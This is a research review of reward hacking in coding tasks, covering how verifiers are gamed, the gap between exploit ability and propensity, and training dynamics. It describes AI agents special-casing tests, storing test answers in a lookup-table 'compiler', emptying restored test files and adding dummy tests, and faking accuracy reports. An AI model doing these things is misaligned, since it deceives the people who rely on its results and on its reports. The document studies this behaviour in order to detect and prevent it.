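# Reward hacking in coding tasks and its relation to general programming skill

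## How coding tasks are graded, and what counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high score without accomplishing the task the score is meant to measure. Developers train language models (systems that generate text, including source code) on coding problems because a computer can run the resulting program and check it without a human reader. This automatic check, usually a suite of tests, is called the verifier. Any program that passes earns reward, including some that don't do the task, and training makes similar programs more likely.

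A program or action that gets past the verifier in this way is an exploit. Some exploits look ingenious, and if an exploit is simply clever code, anything that makes a model a better programmer would also make it a better exploiter. Whether that is true depends on what verifiers reward, and on whether we mean the exploits a model can write or the ones it does write.

### One task through training

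In a simple coding task, a model must write a function that returns a list of numbers in ascending order. The task includes three tests, each pairing an input with an expected output. During training, the model receives the problem statement and generates a program. Generation is partly random, so the same statement can yield different programs. A script runs each program on the three inputs and gives a reward of 1 if every output matches and 0 otherwise. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it generates, to make rewarded programs more likely and unrewarded ones less likely. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

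In a typical small experiment, Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, used GRPO to train a model on 250 short Python tasks, with eight sampled programs per task and 400 rounds of updates. GRPO compares the eight programs with one another, so the model learns nothing from a task if all eight pass or all eight fail. The update also cannot reinforce an exploit that never appears among the samples. But once an exploit appears and passes, the update does not distinguish it from a real solution. As *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) notes, training reinforces any behaviour that satisfies the reward.

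Rewards can have more parts than a single pass or fail. *SimHack* (2026), a study of programming puzzles with a deliberately planted weakness, uses

$$r = 0.5\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{compiles}] + 3\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{passes the full suite or passes a weaker check}]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. A program that solves the puzzle earns 3.5, and so does a program that compiles and satisfies only the weaker check. A weakness of this kind in a training or test environment, planted or accidental, is a loophole.

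RLVR often follows supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. No verifier runs during this stage, but the examples have often been selected with one. For *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) collected about 16,000 worked answers to an arithmetic coding task from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. They fine-tuned smaller models on those answers, then trained them with RLVR. About 1.2% of the answers they kept had passed by cheating, and a filter based only on test results cannot remove them.

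Real training sets have the same trouble. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined 873 of the answers behind an openly released coding model, all of which had passed their tests, and estimated that 6.9% were wrong fixes. (Other language models made that judgement, with no human labels, and a differently conducted review put the share higher.)

Bigger tasks follow the same loop. A repository is a software project's store of files, usually with the history of every change. To build a repository task, engineers find a bug report and the change that fixed the bug, then restore the project to its state just before the fix. The bug report becomes the problem statement. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how the group behind the Qwen models splits the historical change into a fix and a set of tests, and keeps the task only if the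 tests fail without the fix and pass with it. This confirms that the test results differ between those two versions, but as the team points out, it doesn't show that the tests match what was requested in the bug report.

Tests also differ in whether the model can see them. It can read visible tests while it works, whereas hidden tests run only on the finished submission. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, held back a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and left the others in a folder where the model could read and even edit them. Hidden tests catch a program that has only memorised the visible ones, but in three cases a rough shortcut passed both sets because the problem's tests covered the possible inputs badly. In *ImpossibleBench*, a benchmark that measures cheating on tests, hiding all the tests cut successful cheating to near zero but also lowered the models'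 scores on the ordinary versions of the tasks.

### The specification gap

Let $I$ be the set of programs that do what the task's author intended, and $V$ the set of programs the verifier accepts. Ideally the two are the same set. In practice they overlap, and the specification gap is the part where they differ:

- $V \cap I$ holds the honest solutions, which pass because they do the task.
- $V \setminus I$ holds the false accepts, which pass although they don't. This is the room for exploits.
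- $I \setminus V$ holds the false rejects, honest work that earns nothing.

The sorting function described earlier could have three tests: [3, 1, 2] should become [1, 2, 3], the empty list should stay empty, and [7, 4, 4] should become [4, 4, 7]. A general sorting routine passes. So does a lookup table that stores the answers for those three inputs, though it cannot sort anything else. A more innocent failure is a routine that goes through the list once, swapping neighbours that are out of order. It happens to pass all three tests but turns [3, 2, 1] into [2, 1, 3].

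Now suppose the author mistypes the last expected answer as [4, 7]. Every program that does the task, including the general routine, then fails. $V \cap I$ is therefore empty, and the verifier rewards only wrong programs, such as one that sorts and removes duplicates.

| Program | Does the task? | With sound tests | With the mistyped test |
|---|---|---|---|
| General sorting routine | Yes | Passes: honest solution | Fails: false reject |
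| Lookup table copied from the tests | No | Passes: false accept | Passes: false accept |
| One sweep of swaps | No | Passes: false accept | Fails |
| Sort that drops duplicates | No | Fails | Passes: false accept |

The single sweep of swaps is a false accept that nobody would call cheating, and Zhang studied programs like it. The tasks came with about three tests each, and a separate project supplies roughly a hundred more for the same tasks. During training on the original tests, one model was rewarded for 2,821 programs that the larger suite rejected. Zhang confirmed real bugs in about 48% of them; others reflected quirks of the test suites. The largest group of wrong programs showed no sign of deliberate exploitation, and the model already produced the same wrong outputs before training. The Qwen Team similarly treats reward hacking as a special case of false accepts, in which the model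 actively exploits a weakness in the grading rather than passing by accident.

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) defines a verifier's false-positive rate as the share of *incorrect* programs that it accepts, and its false-negative rate as the share of *correct* programs that it rejects. False accepts bear more directly on reward hacking, since they let a model earn reward without solving the task. False rejects can also encourage it, because they remove the reward for correct solutions that would otherwise compete with exploits. They can be common. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of repository tasks, in which the verifiers for at least 59.4% of the tasks rejected correct solutions.

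Suppose that a model finds the historical fix in the project's change log and copies it. The resulting program is correct and so belongs to $I$, but the model did not find and repair the fault itself, as the task asked. The Qwen Team makes this point about repository tasks, where the tests inspect only the final state of the files. For models that can run commands, each member of $I$ and $V$ must therefore include both the program and the actions that produced it. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, scores correctness and exploitation separately, so a run can count as both.

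### The common families of exploit

Most exploits in coding tasks belong to one of four families.

*Special-casing the tests* means writing code that works for the particular inputs under test but doesn't solve the general problem. The most obvious example is a lookup table of expected outputs, but returning a constant can sometimes work too. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) describes a page-layout task in which one fixed value is right for most elements, so the task's designers give credit for an element only if all of its layout values are correct.

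*Altering the check* means changing the tests, the scoring code or the comparison they rely on, so that a wrong answer registers as right.

*Finding a leaked answer* means taking the solution from somewhere in the environment. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that early in training, models retrieved fixes from a project's change history or copied working code from leftover build folders.

*Faking a required output* means producing something that has the right form without doing the work. One of Thaman's tasks asks for a trained statistical model and a report of its accuracy. A system invented plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty model file.

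Other lists are more detailed. Thaman's has six categories, including attempts to crash or stall the grader. The choice of categories matters less than where each study draws the line between reward hacking and other behavior, and studies differ widely on this. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) does not count reading the test file without editing it, but counts any edit, successful or not. Thaman's benchmark counts a run as an exploit if the model merely reads the grader's private data.

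Gabor and colleagues treat rough shortcuts, such as code that handles small inputs properly but returns a fixed answer for large ones, as a grey area and don't count them as reward hacking. One of their coding agents hard-coded answers on 2.1% of 145 problems and submitted rough shortcuts on a further 20.7%, so counting the shortcuts would raise its reward hacking rate roughly tenfold. Exploit rates from two studies are therefore hard to compare without knowing what each study counted and out of how many attempts.

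### One term, several meanings

Researchers also disagree about what "reward hacking" refers to. The essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes two phenomena. Misspecified-reward exploitation happens during training, when a model comes to score highly on its training reward through a strategy that its developers would have preferred not to reward. In task gaming, a model cheats on an assigned task, whatever the cause.

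Exploiting a faulty training reward and cheating on an assigned task often happen together, as when training rewards a model for tampering with tests and the model keeps doing so after release. But either can happen without the other. A model that learned to flatter because its training reward favoured flattery has exploited a faulty reward without cheating on any assigned task. Conversely, the essay points to experiments in which models learned to cheat from reading documents about reward hacking, or from training in which every label was correct.

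METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, uses "reward hacking" for any kind of cheating on its tests. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) notes in a footnote that the models receive no reward for their scores on these tests. METR takes the cheating as evidence that the models learned it in training, where it was rewarded. In the comments below the essay, its author replies that this is only one possible cause. Training on sound tasks may have taught the models a persistence that also led them to cheat. This explanation is speculative, but it is the most relevant one to the relation between exploits and programming skill.

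*AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats "specification gaming" as a synonym of "reward hacking", but some use it more broadly. Thaman keeps "reward hacking" for exploits aimed at the reward or the measurement, and uses "specification gaming" for any case in which a system satisfies the letter of an objective but misses its purpose. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as gaming if it is unintended and scores highly. Its settings include a non-coding one, in which a customer-service assistant can raise its ratings by withholding the feedback link from angry customers.

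Here, reward hacking means passing the verifier with work that does not do the intended task, whether in training or after release, and regardless of what caused the behaviour. The definition has to leave the cause open so that we can ask whether sound training also produces reward hacking. If it covered only behaviour that a faulty reward had reinforced, the answer would be no by definition.

The definition also doesn't consider what the model understood. NIST, the US standards agency, takes the same approach to evaluations, where the criterion is whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent. Taken literally, the definition would also cover the single sweep of swaps, so it needs an exception for honest attempts with undetected bugs, which are false accepts rather than exploits. Some studies can't distinguish between the two.

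### When the tests themselves are wrong

Faulty tests make reward hacking even harder to identify. With the mistyped sorting test, a model that sees all three tests can pass them only by writing something other than a correct function. Adding a special case for [7, 4, 4] could be cheating or a reasonable reading of what the author seems to want. Dropping duplicates is harder to judge, since a programmer might honestly infer from the test that duplicates should be removed.

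Gabor and colleagues unintentionally included nine ambiguous problems among their 154. In these, the tests contradicted the problem statement or accepted only one of several valid answers. For at least one of the nine, the accepted answer was arbitrary, so special-casing or changing the tests was essentially the only way to pass. OpenAI's Codex agent hard-coded answers on 0.7% of the unambiguous problems and on four of the nine ambiguous ones. Nine problems is a small sample, but a handful of bad tests could clearly account for much of a measured exploit rate.

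*ImpossibleBench* uses defective tests deliberately to measure cheating. It takes tasks from existing benchmarks and alters the tests to contradict the written specification, either by changing one expected answer or by adding a test that conflicts with another. No honest solution can pass, so the pass rate measures how often models cheat. Nobody has to judge each program by eye, but the result depends heavily on the instructions. One version of the prompt told models to follow the specification *and* pass all the tests, which is impossible. With that prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 passed more than 85% of the impossible puzzles.

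Contradictory instructions cannot be the whole explanation, because the pass rate on impossible tests stayed above 85% even when the prompt did not demand that models pass them. The rate fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3 when the prompt told the models to stop and report any flawed test. A model that passes an impossible test may be cheating, or it may have taken the tests as the better guide to what the user wants, and the pass rate alone cannot distinguish between the two.

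### Ability and propensity

Exploit ability is how often a model produces a working exploit when asked for one. Exploit propensity is how often it uses an exploit when nobody has asked. The claim that better programmers are better exploiters could be true of only one of these. For example, a model with more programming skill might produce working exploits more often when asked, but use them no more often when not asked.

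Rajan's audit shows what asking looks like. A model received a bug report, the tests and the opening lines of the correct fix, with instructions to write up to three patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem. An attack succeeded if a patch passed and then behaved differently from the correct fix on some input. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 managed this on 22.4% of 49 tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%, averaged over three runs. (Counting only differences on inputs that the bug report itself mentions, the figures fall to 8.2% and 21.8%.)

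That is roughly what the clever-code view predicts for ability, although two models from one developer differ in many ways besides programming skill. The result isn't evidence about propensity, because the models were instructed to use the exploit. Counting every passing patch as an exploit would also overstate the ability to exploit. When Rajan withheld the correct fix from the prompt, 28 of the 91 passing patches were the correct fix.

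Measuring both a model's ability to find exploits and its propensity to use them requires giving it the same problems twice, once with a request to look for exploits and once without. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, built a test bed for this with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own weak verifier, and a secure verifier identifies programs that only the weak one accepts. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes two models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, after fine-tuning on examples of exploits. The two had about the same exploit ability but differed at least fivefold in propensity. When asked to find exploits of types absent from the fine-tuning examples, both succeeded about 35% of the time. Without the request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

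Researchers do not always use "capability" and "propensity" this way. Thaman describes *ImpossibleBench* as a measure of the capability for fabrication, because its tasks have no honest solution. By the definitions above, it measures propensity under an unusual kind of pressure, since nobody asks the models to cheat and the strictest prompts forbid it.

The two quantities are not fully independent. A model cannot use an exploit it cannot write, so a low unprompted rate may reflect either inability or restraint. In one office task, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models without reinforcement learning for reasoning often could not get far enough to attempt an exploit. They designed some of their settings so that the exploit takes little skill, which lets them compare the propensities of weak and strong models. They acknowledge that these settings may miss the more complex exploits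 of the strongest models.

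## The claim that exploits are clever code, tested on the exploits themselves

The harder exploits are to write, the more programming skill limits reward hacking, and reading exploits is one way to judge how hard they are to write. But the claim that an exploit is simply clever code can mean several things, and an exploit that supports one meaning may be irrelevant to another.

### Three readings of the claim

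In its weakest form, the claim is that writing an exploit takes programming skill, because an exploit is a program or a series of commands. This is nearly true by definition and not very informative, since it doesn't specify how much skill is needed. If two lines of code are enough to pass the tests, almost any coding model already has the skill, and more practice would add nothing.

The more ambitious problem-solving reading holds that searching for a program that passes is the same activity whether or not the program is honest, so legitimate training (training in which only honest solutions earn reward or serve as examples) also makes a model better at finding exploits. Part of this idea appears in *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind essay by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020). They describe a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one but learned to flip the red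 block over, because its reward depended on the height of that block's underside. They place this on the same spectrum as Move 37, which surprised Go experts and helped DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. They credit the agent's ingenuity in both cases. Whether we welcome the result depends on whether the objective matched what the designers wanted.

That falls short of supporting the problem-solving reading, because the robot arm trained on the faulty reward itself. The essay does not imply that practice on well-specified tasks would have taught it to flip blocks. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* comes closer with its persistence explanation, but persistence is not a skill at finding gaps. Thaman asks whether reinforcement learning itself increases reward hacking or merely coincides with other changes, such as greater capability. A comparison of sibling models indicated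 that it does increase reward hacking, but that finding is about reinforcement learning in general, not legitimate training specifically.

Krakovna and colleagues accept, with qualifications, that a system gaming its objective is evidence of intelligence. For someone developing learning algorithms, gaming is "a good sign" because the aim is to build agents that achieve whatever objective they receive. For someone who wants a particular task done, such as stacking blocks, it is a problem, which they attribute to the misspecified task, not the algorithm. They also warn that a very good algorithm might find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss. If exploit rates measured intelligence, they should have risen as models improved, but Gabor and colleagues found no significant trend over time on their benchmark.

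### Two rival explanations

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui calls current coding models' exploits a learned shortcut, acquired in training environments that leak the answer, and rejects outright the view that they show intelligence. On this account, the habit has little to do with programming skill. A model that has often earned reward by finding the historical fix in a project's change log will look there again, as it would repeat any other technique that worked.

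The other rival explanation is that models learn exploits from text. In pre-training, the stage before reinforcement learning, a language model learns from an enormous body of text, some of which describes test frameworks, grading scripts and ways to cheat them. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* notes that documents about reward hacking could easily slip into pre-training and may already have done so. Such documents can teach a model what it needs to know to carry out an exploit. For *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), researchers exposed four models to synthetic documents about the test environment, then gave them reinforcement learning on coding tasks with a prompt that did not mention reward hacking. All four began to exploit the tests. But the exploits also earned reward, so the experiment shows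 only the combined effect of the text and the reward.

These explanations make different predictions about legitimate training, held-out exploits (types that researchers exclude from training and use only for testing) and stronger models.

| Account | Legitimate training | Held-out exploits | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming reading | Raises exploit ability until the model has the skill an exploit needs; no prediction for propensity | Success depends on how hard the exploit is to write | Better at difficult exploits, no better at easy ones |
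| Problem-solving reading | Raises exploit ability, including the ability to find gaps | Nearly as easy as familiar types of the same difficulty | Find more exploits when asked, and subtler ones |
| Intelligence reading | Raises exploit rates only so far as it makes the model more intelligent | Intelligent models find them unaided | Exploit rates rise with general capability |
| Learned shortcut | No increase | Rare, unless they resemble exploits that earned reward | No rise from capability alone; rates follow the training environments |
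| Knowledge from text | No new knowledge of exploits | Common for types described in the text, even if they never earned reward | Some rise, if larger models remember more of what they read |

The predictions for stronger models are the least useful for telling the accounts apart. A newer model usually has more programming skill than its predecessor, but it was also trained on different text and in different environments, so a rise in exploits would fit nearly every row. The predictions for legitimate training are more useful, since a rise in exploit ability after such training would favour the clever-code readings over both rivals. A fall in the exploit rate would be harder to interpret, because a model that gets better at the tasks has less need to exploit anything, and its exploit rate could drop even while its exploit ability grows.

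The accounts can all be partly right. A model might read about a weakness in a test framework, earn reward for using it, and rely on ordinary programming skill to get the details right.

### Noticing, choosing and carrying out

To see where skill could matter, it helps to split the use of an exploit into steps. The model has to notice a gap, choose to use it, and write something that gets through:

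$$P(\text{exploit}) = P(\text{notice}) \times P(\text{choose} \mid \text{notice}) \times P(\text{carry out} \mid \text{choose})$$

The vertical bar means "given", so the middle factor is the probability that a model that has noticed the gap decides to use it. The last factor is conditional on the model having both noticed the gap and decided to use it.

Suppose a model notices the gap on half of its tasks, tries to exploit it in a tenth of those cases, and succeeds in 80% of its attempts. Its exploit rate is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8, or 4%. If better programming skill made every attempt succeed, the rate would rise only to 5%. If the model instead tried twice as often, the rate would rise to 8%. Better skill makes the most difference when attempts were previously unlikely to succeed.

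Asking a model for an exploit pushes the middle factor, choice, towards 1, so exploit ability is roughly the product of noticing and carrying out. Dividing propensity by ability then gives an estimate of the probability that a model chooses to exploit. For the two models that EleutherAI tested on held-out exploits, this estimate is about 0.7 for GPT-OSS and below 0.15 for Qwen. The estimate is crude because asking for exploits also makes a model more likely to notice them. But the two models have similar ability, which suggests that their behaviour differs mostly because of something other than skill at writing exploits.

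Programming skill should make a model more likely to carry out an exploit, up to the point where the exploit is easy for it. Skill should probably also help it notice exploits, since a model that understands test frameworks can see what a test suite leaves unchecked. A model could also notice a gap because it has read about a similar one, or because looking for gaps earned it reward before.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) separately measures something close to noticing. A judge model reads another model's reasoning and gives one score for how far it predicts what the evaluator will accept, and another for how far it assesses whether the solution does the intended task. In the environment studied, visible exploits appeared only once direct probes also showed that the model could anticipate the evaluator's behaviour, and both emerged only above a certain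 model size. Training to follow instructions seemed to strengthen this anticipation, while safety behaviour partly kept it from turning into exploits. So a model can have the knowledge needed for an exploit and not act on it. The size threshold fits the idea that noticing takes capability, but larger models also remember more text, and size is a poor measure of programming skill.

There's no obvious reason why greater programming skill would make a model more likely to choose an exploit. It might well make the model less likely to do so, because a model that can solve the task honestly has less to gain from an exploit.

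Finished exploits are evidence mainly about the last of the three factors. If a process with no programming skill produces an exploit, skill is not necessary for it. An elaborate exploit from a skilled model does not show that skill was necessary, because a much simpler one may have worked. The code also does not show whether the model learned the trick from honest tasks, from rewarded cheating or from text.

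### Program repair without understanding

Automated program repair systems have produced exploits without understanding the programs they change. A generate-and-validate repair system takes a faulty program and a test suite in which at least one test exposes the fault. It modifies the program and accepts any version that passes the whole suite. GenProg, the best known of these systems, uses an evolutionary search that favours candidates passing more tests. The test results are its only information about what the program is for.

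GenProg's developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large software projects. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked those patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, along with patches from RSRepair, which replaces GenProg's evolutionary search with a random one, and from a third system, AE. They also built Kali, which can only remove functionality. It can delete a line or block of code, force a condition to be always true or always false, or make a function return early.

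| System | Bugs reported as fixed | Bugs with a patch that produces the tests' correct outputs | Bugs with a correct patch | Passing patches equivalent to a single deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 | 104 of 110 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 | 37 of 44 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 | 22 of 27 |
| Kali | – | 27 | 3 | All, by design |

GenProg produced a correct patch for only 2 of the 55 bugs for which its verifier had accepted one. Some of the acceptance scripts checked only that the program finished without signalling an error, not that its output was correct. For 37 of the 55 bugs, no reported patch produced correct outputs even on the tests used to accept it. Most of the remaining patches did produce correct outputs on those tests, but only by removing functionality that the tests barely covered. Some of these deletions introduced security vulnerabilities.

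(The list of 105 bugs was itself imperfect. Qi and colleagues found that 36 of the changes behind it were deliberate changes in what the software did, so there had been no bug to fix.)

GenProg was much better at passing the tests than at repairing programs. When the researchers corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches and ran GenProg again, it produced no patches. One likely reason is that its search space contained few correct patches. Another system's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and only 3 of those patches were in GenProg's. The tests also provided little guidance for the search. In most cases the unmodified program failed only one test, so the results couldn't show whether a candidate that still failed it was close to passing.

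Kali did at least as well with cruder edits. It produced test-passing patches for 27 bugs, compared with GenProg's 18, and correct patches for 3, compared with GenProg's 2. The older systems' extra complexity gave them no advantage on these tests. Adding knowledge about programming did help with real repairs. Prophet, a system that learned the features of successful patches from a large database of human changes, generated correct patches for 14 of the bugs.

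GenProg's deletion patches count as exploits, even though the program had no awareness of cheating. It searched only for patches that would pass the tests, so the deletions were not honest repair attempts with undetected bugs.

Some of GenProg's patches look sly. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects anecdotes from researchers who work with evolutionary search. In one, GenProg had to repair a faulty sorting program, and the tests checked only that the output was in order. The repaired program always returned an empty list, which is never out of order. In another, the tests compared the program's output with a file of trusted answers. GenProg produced a version that deleted the file and output nothing, so the comparison found no difference. Random edits and a careless comparison were enough to produce this result, though many readers would take it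 as evidence of cunning if a language model did the same.

These anecdotes were picked because they are striking, so they don't show how often such things happen. But one case is enough to show that tampering with a check doesn't require understanding what the check is.

### Easy exploits by language models

Many of language models' exploits need hardly any skill, although the models could in principle write more sophisticated ones. EleutherAI's 26 types of exploit include trivial ones, such as inserting a particular string. In a mathematics experiment in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), the prompt contained a leaked answer as a hint. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, learned to copy the hint and failed when the researchers removed or replaced it. Copying an answer takes less skill than finding one, in programming as well as in mathematics.

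In software that has to run fast, an exploit can be a single edit. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) includes an earlier set of experiments in which models repeatedly modified code to speed it up. The models optimised a public score, such as the speed of one component in isolation, while the researchers kept a private score for more realistic use. The paper's examples of one-edit exploits include tuning the code to a few input sizes and changing a global setting for numerical precision.

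On 43 GPU coding tasks, the models' public scores rose much more often than their private ones. The share of tasks with a public improvement exceeded the share with a private one by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100. Nobody trained the models between steps, so the gap grew because they searched for longer with the same underlying skill. The measure counts any public gain without a private gain, including honest optimisations that failed to carry over. Even so, the pattern resembles GenProg's, where testing more candidates with a loose check led to more false accepts.

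### A compiler that looked up its answers

One exploit in the main *SpecBench* experiments looks like a much better example of clever code. The benchmark has 30 large programming tasks, from a parser for a simple data format to an operating system kernel. Models can run a visible set of tests that check each feature on its own. A hidden set tests the same features in combination, as real users would use them.

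In one task, OpenAI's Codex agent had to write a C compiler, which translates C code into machine instructions. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and saved their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" then identified each incoming program by a digital fingerprint, looked up the saved output and generated code to print it. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

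The table is long, but it uses the same idea as the lookup table for three sorting tests. To build it, the agent had to run a compiler, fingerprint a file and emit a program that prints fixed text, all of which are routine compared with translating C. In the same run, the agent had already written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which took more skill but scored worse than the table, passing 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones.

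Codex wrote the table, but a separate program, AIDE, picked it over the real compiler. AIDE keeps a tree of candidate programs and builds on those with the highest visible scores. In this case, the probability of choosing an exploit depended partly on the search procedure, and making the model more honest after it had written the table would not have changed the selection.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, without reference to *SpecBench*. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests, nearly the same as the lookup table, and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Most of its failures came from accepting invalid programs, which its developers' own test suite had never checked for. We can therefore infer almost nothing about how much skill went into a program from a visible score of about 97%.

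The lookup table is also unusual. Deliberate exploits were rare in *SpecBench*, and most of the difference between visible and hidden scores came from features that worked separately but failed when combined. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The researchers include these cases in their measure of reward hacking but say the agent was not deliberately cheating. By this report's definition, these cases are honest attempts with undetected bugs, so the finding that the difference shrinks in stronger models is mainly about unfinished work.

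### 132 bypasses that earned nothing

Elaborate exploit attempts are more common when the tasks are very large and the verifier is strict. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) set 20 projects that they estimate would take a human expert 40 to 400 hours each. They tested 13 combinations of a model and the software that lets it run commands, running each combination five times per project, for a total of 1,300 trials.

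A language model helped audit every trial, using the commands, the submitted files and the verifier's output. It gave each trial a suspicion score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.3 or more, which 13.8% of trials received, meant that the agent had done something exploit-like, such as probing the verifier or opening a solution file. A score of 0.85 or more, which 132 trials (10.2%) received, meant that the final submission contained a deliberate attempt to bypass the verifier. None of these 132 trials earned any reward, so none was strictly an exploit, which has to pass the verifier.

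Some exploits took considerable expertise. One task was to rewrite Kubernetes, a large system for running software across many machines, in another programming language. A submission had to pass at least 3,000 tests with no failures. After about 25 steps, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro concluded that doing the task honestly was infeasible. The verifier restored the original test files before scoring, so the model set up the build process to empty them after the restore and add 3,005 dummy tests. This required a detailed understanding of the order of the grader's steps, but an integrity check caught the exploit.

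In another project, Gemini 3.5 Flash worked on an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs. The interpreter had to reject invalid input. After a good deal of legitimate work, at around step 1,500, the model decided to fill in the missing validity checker with code that recognised the invalid examples in the test suite. Desai and colleagues call this the most sophisticated bypass they found, partly because the checker looked real and would have been hard for a simple scan to spot. The bypass failed because the verifier rebuilt its tests from the official specification at scoring time, so the stored answers no longer matched.

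*SWE-Marathon* also has a C compiler task, in which GPT-5.5 used a shortcut similar to Codex's in *SpecBench*. After more than 500 steps, it stopped implementing difficult language features and wrote outputs by hand to match the visible tests. This approach got 97% of the visible score in *SpecBench* but no reward in *SWE-Marathon*, because the *SWE-Marathon* verifier included a scan for this kind of shortcut.

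Before release, the designers instructed other models to attack the tasks and patched 12 concrete exploits found this way. During the trials, further checks screened for altered tests, tampered tools, forbidden libraries and cached answers. Zero successful exploits in 1,300 trials is therefore evidence about this set of defences rather than a general limit on what models can exploit. The true number may also be higher, because the audit could find only cheating that left traces. A bypass that got past both the verifier and the auditor would be recorded as an honest success.

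GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26.0% of its 200 trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22.0%, while Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 0.5%. All three are advanced coding models, so it's hard to explain a fiftyfold difference by their ability to write a bypass. It looks more like a difference in their tendency to try one, though the models also come from different developers and ran in partly different software.

### How much skill an exploit needs

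The skill needed for an exploit depends more on the verifier than on the task. When a script checks only whether a program finishes normally, deleting code can be enough, and random search will find the deletion. When the tests are fixed and visible, the model has to realise that it can store their answers, but the programming is then simple. A verifier that restores altered files, regenerates its tests and scans for known shortcuts is much harder to fool. Exploiting it requires knowledge of build tools and graders, and the models in *SWE-Marathon* that had this knowledge still failed.

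The programming reading therefore holds for strict verifiers but explains almost nothing about exploits of loose ones. This weakens the general claim that a better programmer must be a better exploiter. Exploiting a loose check takes so little skill that extra training could hardly improve a model's execution. Training could still help the model notice gaps, and the problem-solving reading may explain more there, but finished exploits don't show how the model came to notice the gaps.

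Exploits are also meant to save work, and apparently they do. In *SWE-Marathon*, attempted exploits used between 0.05 and 0.45 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) as honest attempts at the same task. But these exploits all failed. One that beat the same verifier might have used many more tokens, perhaps as many as doing the task honestly, and the designers say they intended their checks to have this effect.

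The view that exploits show intelligence fits the evidence worst. GenProg and Kali passed tests without understanding anything, the lookup table scored higher than a real compiler that was much harder to write, and the cleverest bypass in *SWE-Marathon* earned the same zero as the crudest. An exploit can be ingenious, but passing the check doesn't show that it is. To judge that, we'd have to know how strict the check was and how many attempts came before it.

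## Experiments that leave a loophole open during training

Researchers study how a model comes to use an exploit by leaving a loophole open during RLVR and recording how often the model's programs use it. These experiments can show how rewarded cheating spreads and whether a model has to become a better programmer for that to happen. Because the exploits earn reward, the experiments can't show whether legitimate training would also lead a model to cheat.

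### How a rare exploit becomes a habit

Imagine a model that has only two ways to answer a task. With probability $p$ it uses an exploit, which earns an average reward of $r$. Otherwise it makes an honest attempt, which earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so its average reward equals the honest success rate $s$. Training favours whichever strategy earns more. In an idealised version of RLVR, the log-odds of exploiting grow at a steady rate:

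$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\eta\,(r-s)$$

Here $t$ is training time and $\eta$ sets the speed of learning. When the log-odds rise steadily, the odds of exploiting, $p/(1-p)$, grow by the same factor in every equal stretch of training.

If the exploit always works, $r=1$. Starting from a rate of $p_0$, the time until exploits make up half of all samples is

$$T=\frac{1}{\eta\,(1-s)}\,\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$$

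For a starting rate of 0.09%, the logarithm is about 7.0. $T$ is then 7.0/0.8, or about 8.8 in units of $1/\eta$, when the honest success rate is 20%, and 7.0/0.1, or about 70, when it is 90%. The exploit therefore reaches half of all samples eight times faster in the model that is worse at the task. In both cases, it stays below 10% of samples for more than two thirds of that time and then rises quickly.

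Programming skill raises $s$, which slows the spread of exploits, but it may also hasten their spread by raising $p_0$ or $r$, if a better programmer is more likely to find an exploit or to make it work. The first model solves 20% of the tasks. A stronger one that solves 50% but starts out exploiting ten times as often takes about 7% longer to reach half, because its higher rate of honest success slightly outweighs its head start.

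### What the two-strategy model leaves out

The equation treats even a tiny probability as a steady pressure, but real training has to sample an exploit before it can reinforce it. With 16 samples per task and a rate of 0.09%, the chance that a group contains at least one exploit is

$$1-(1-0.0009)^{16}\approx 1.4\%$$

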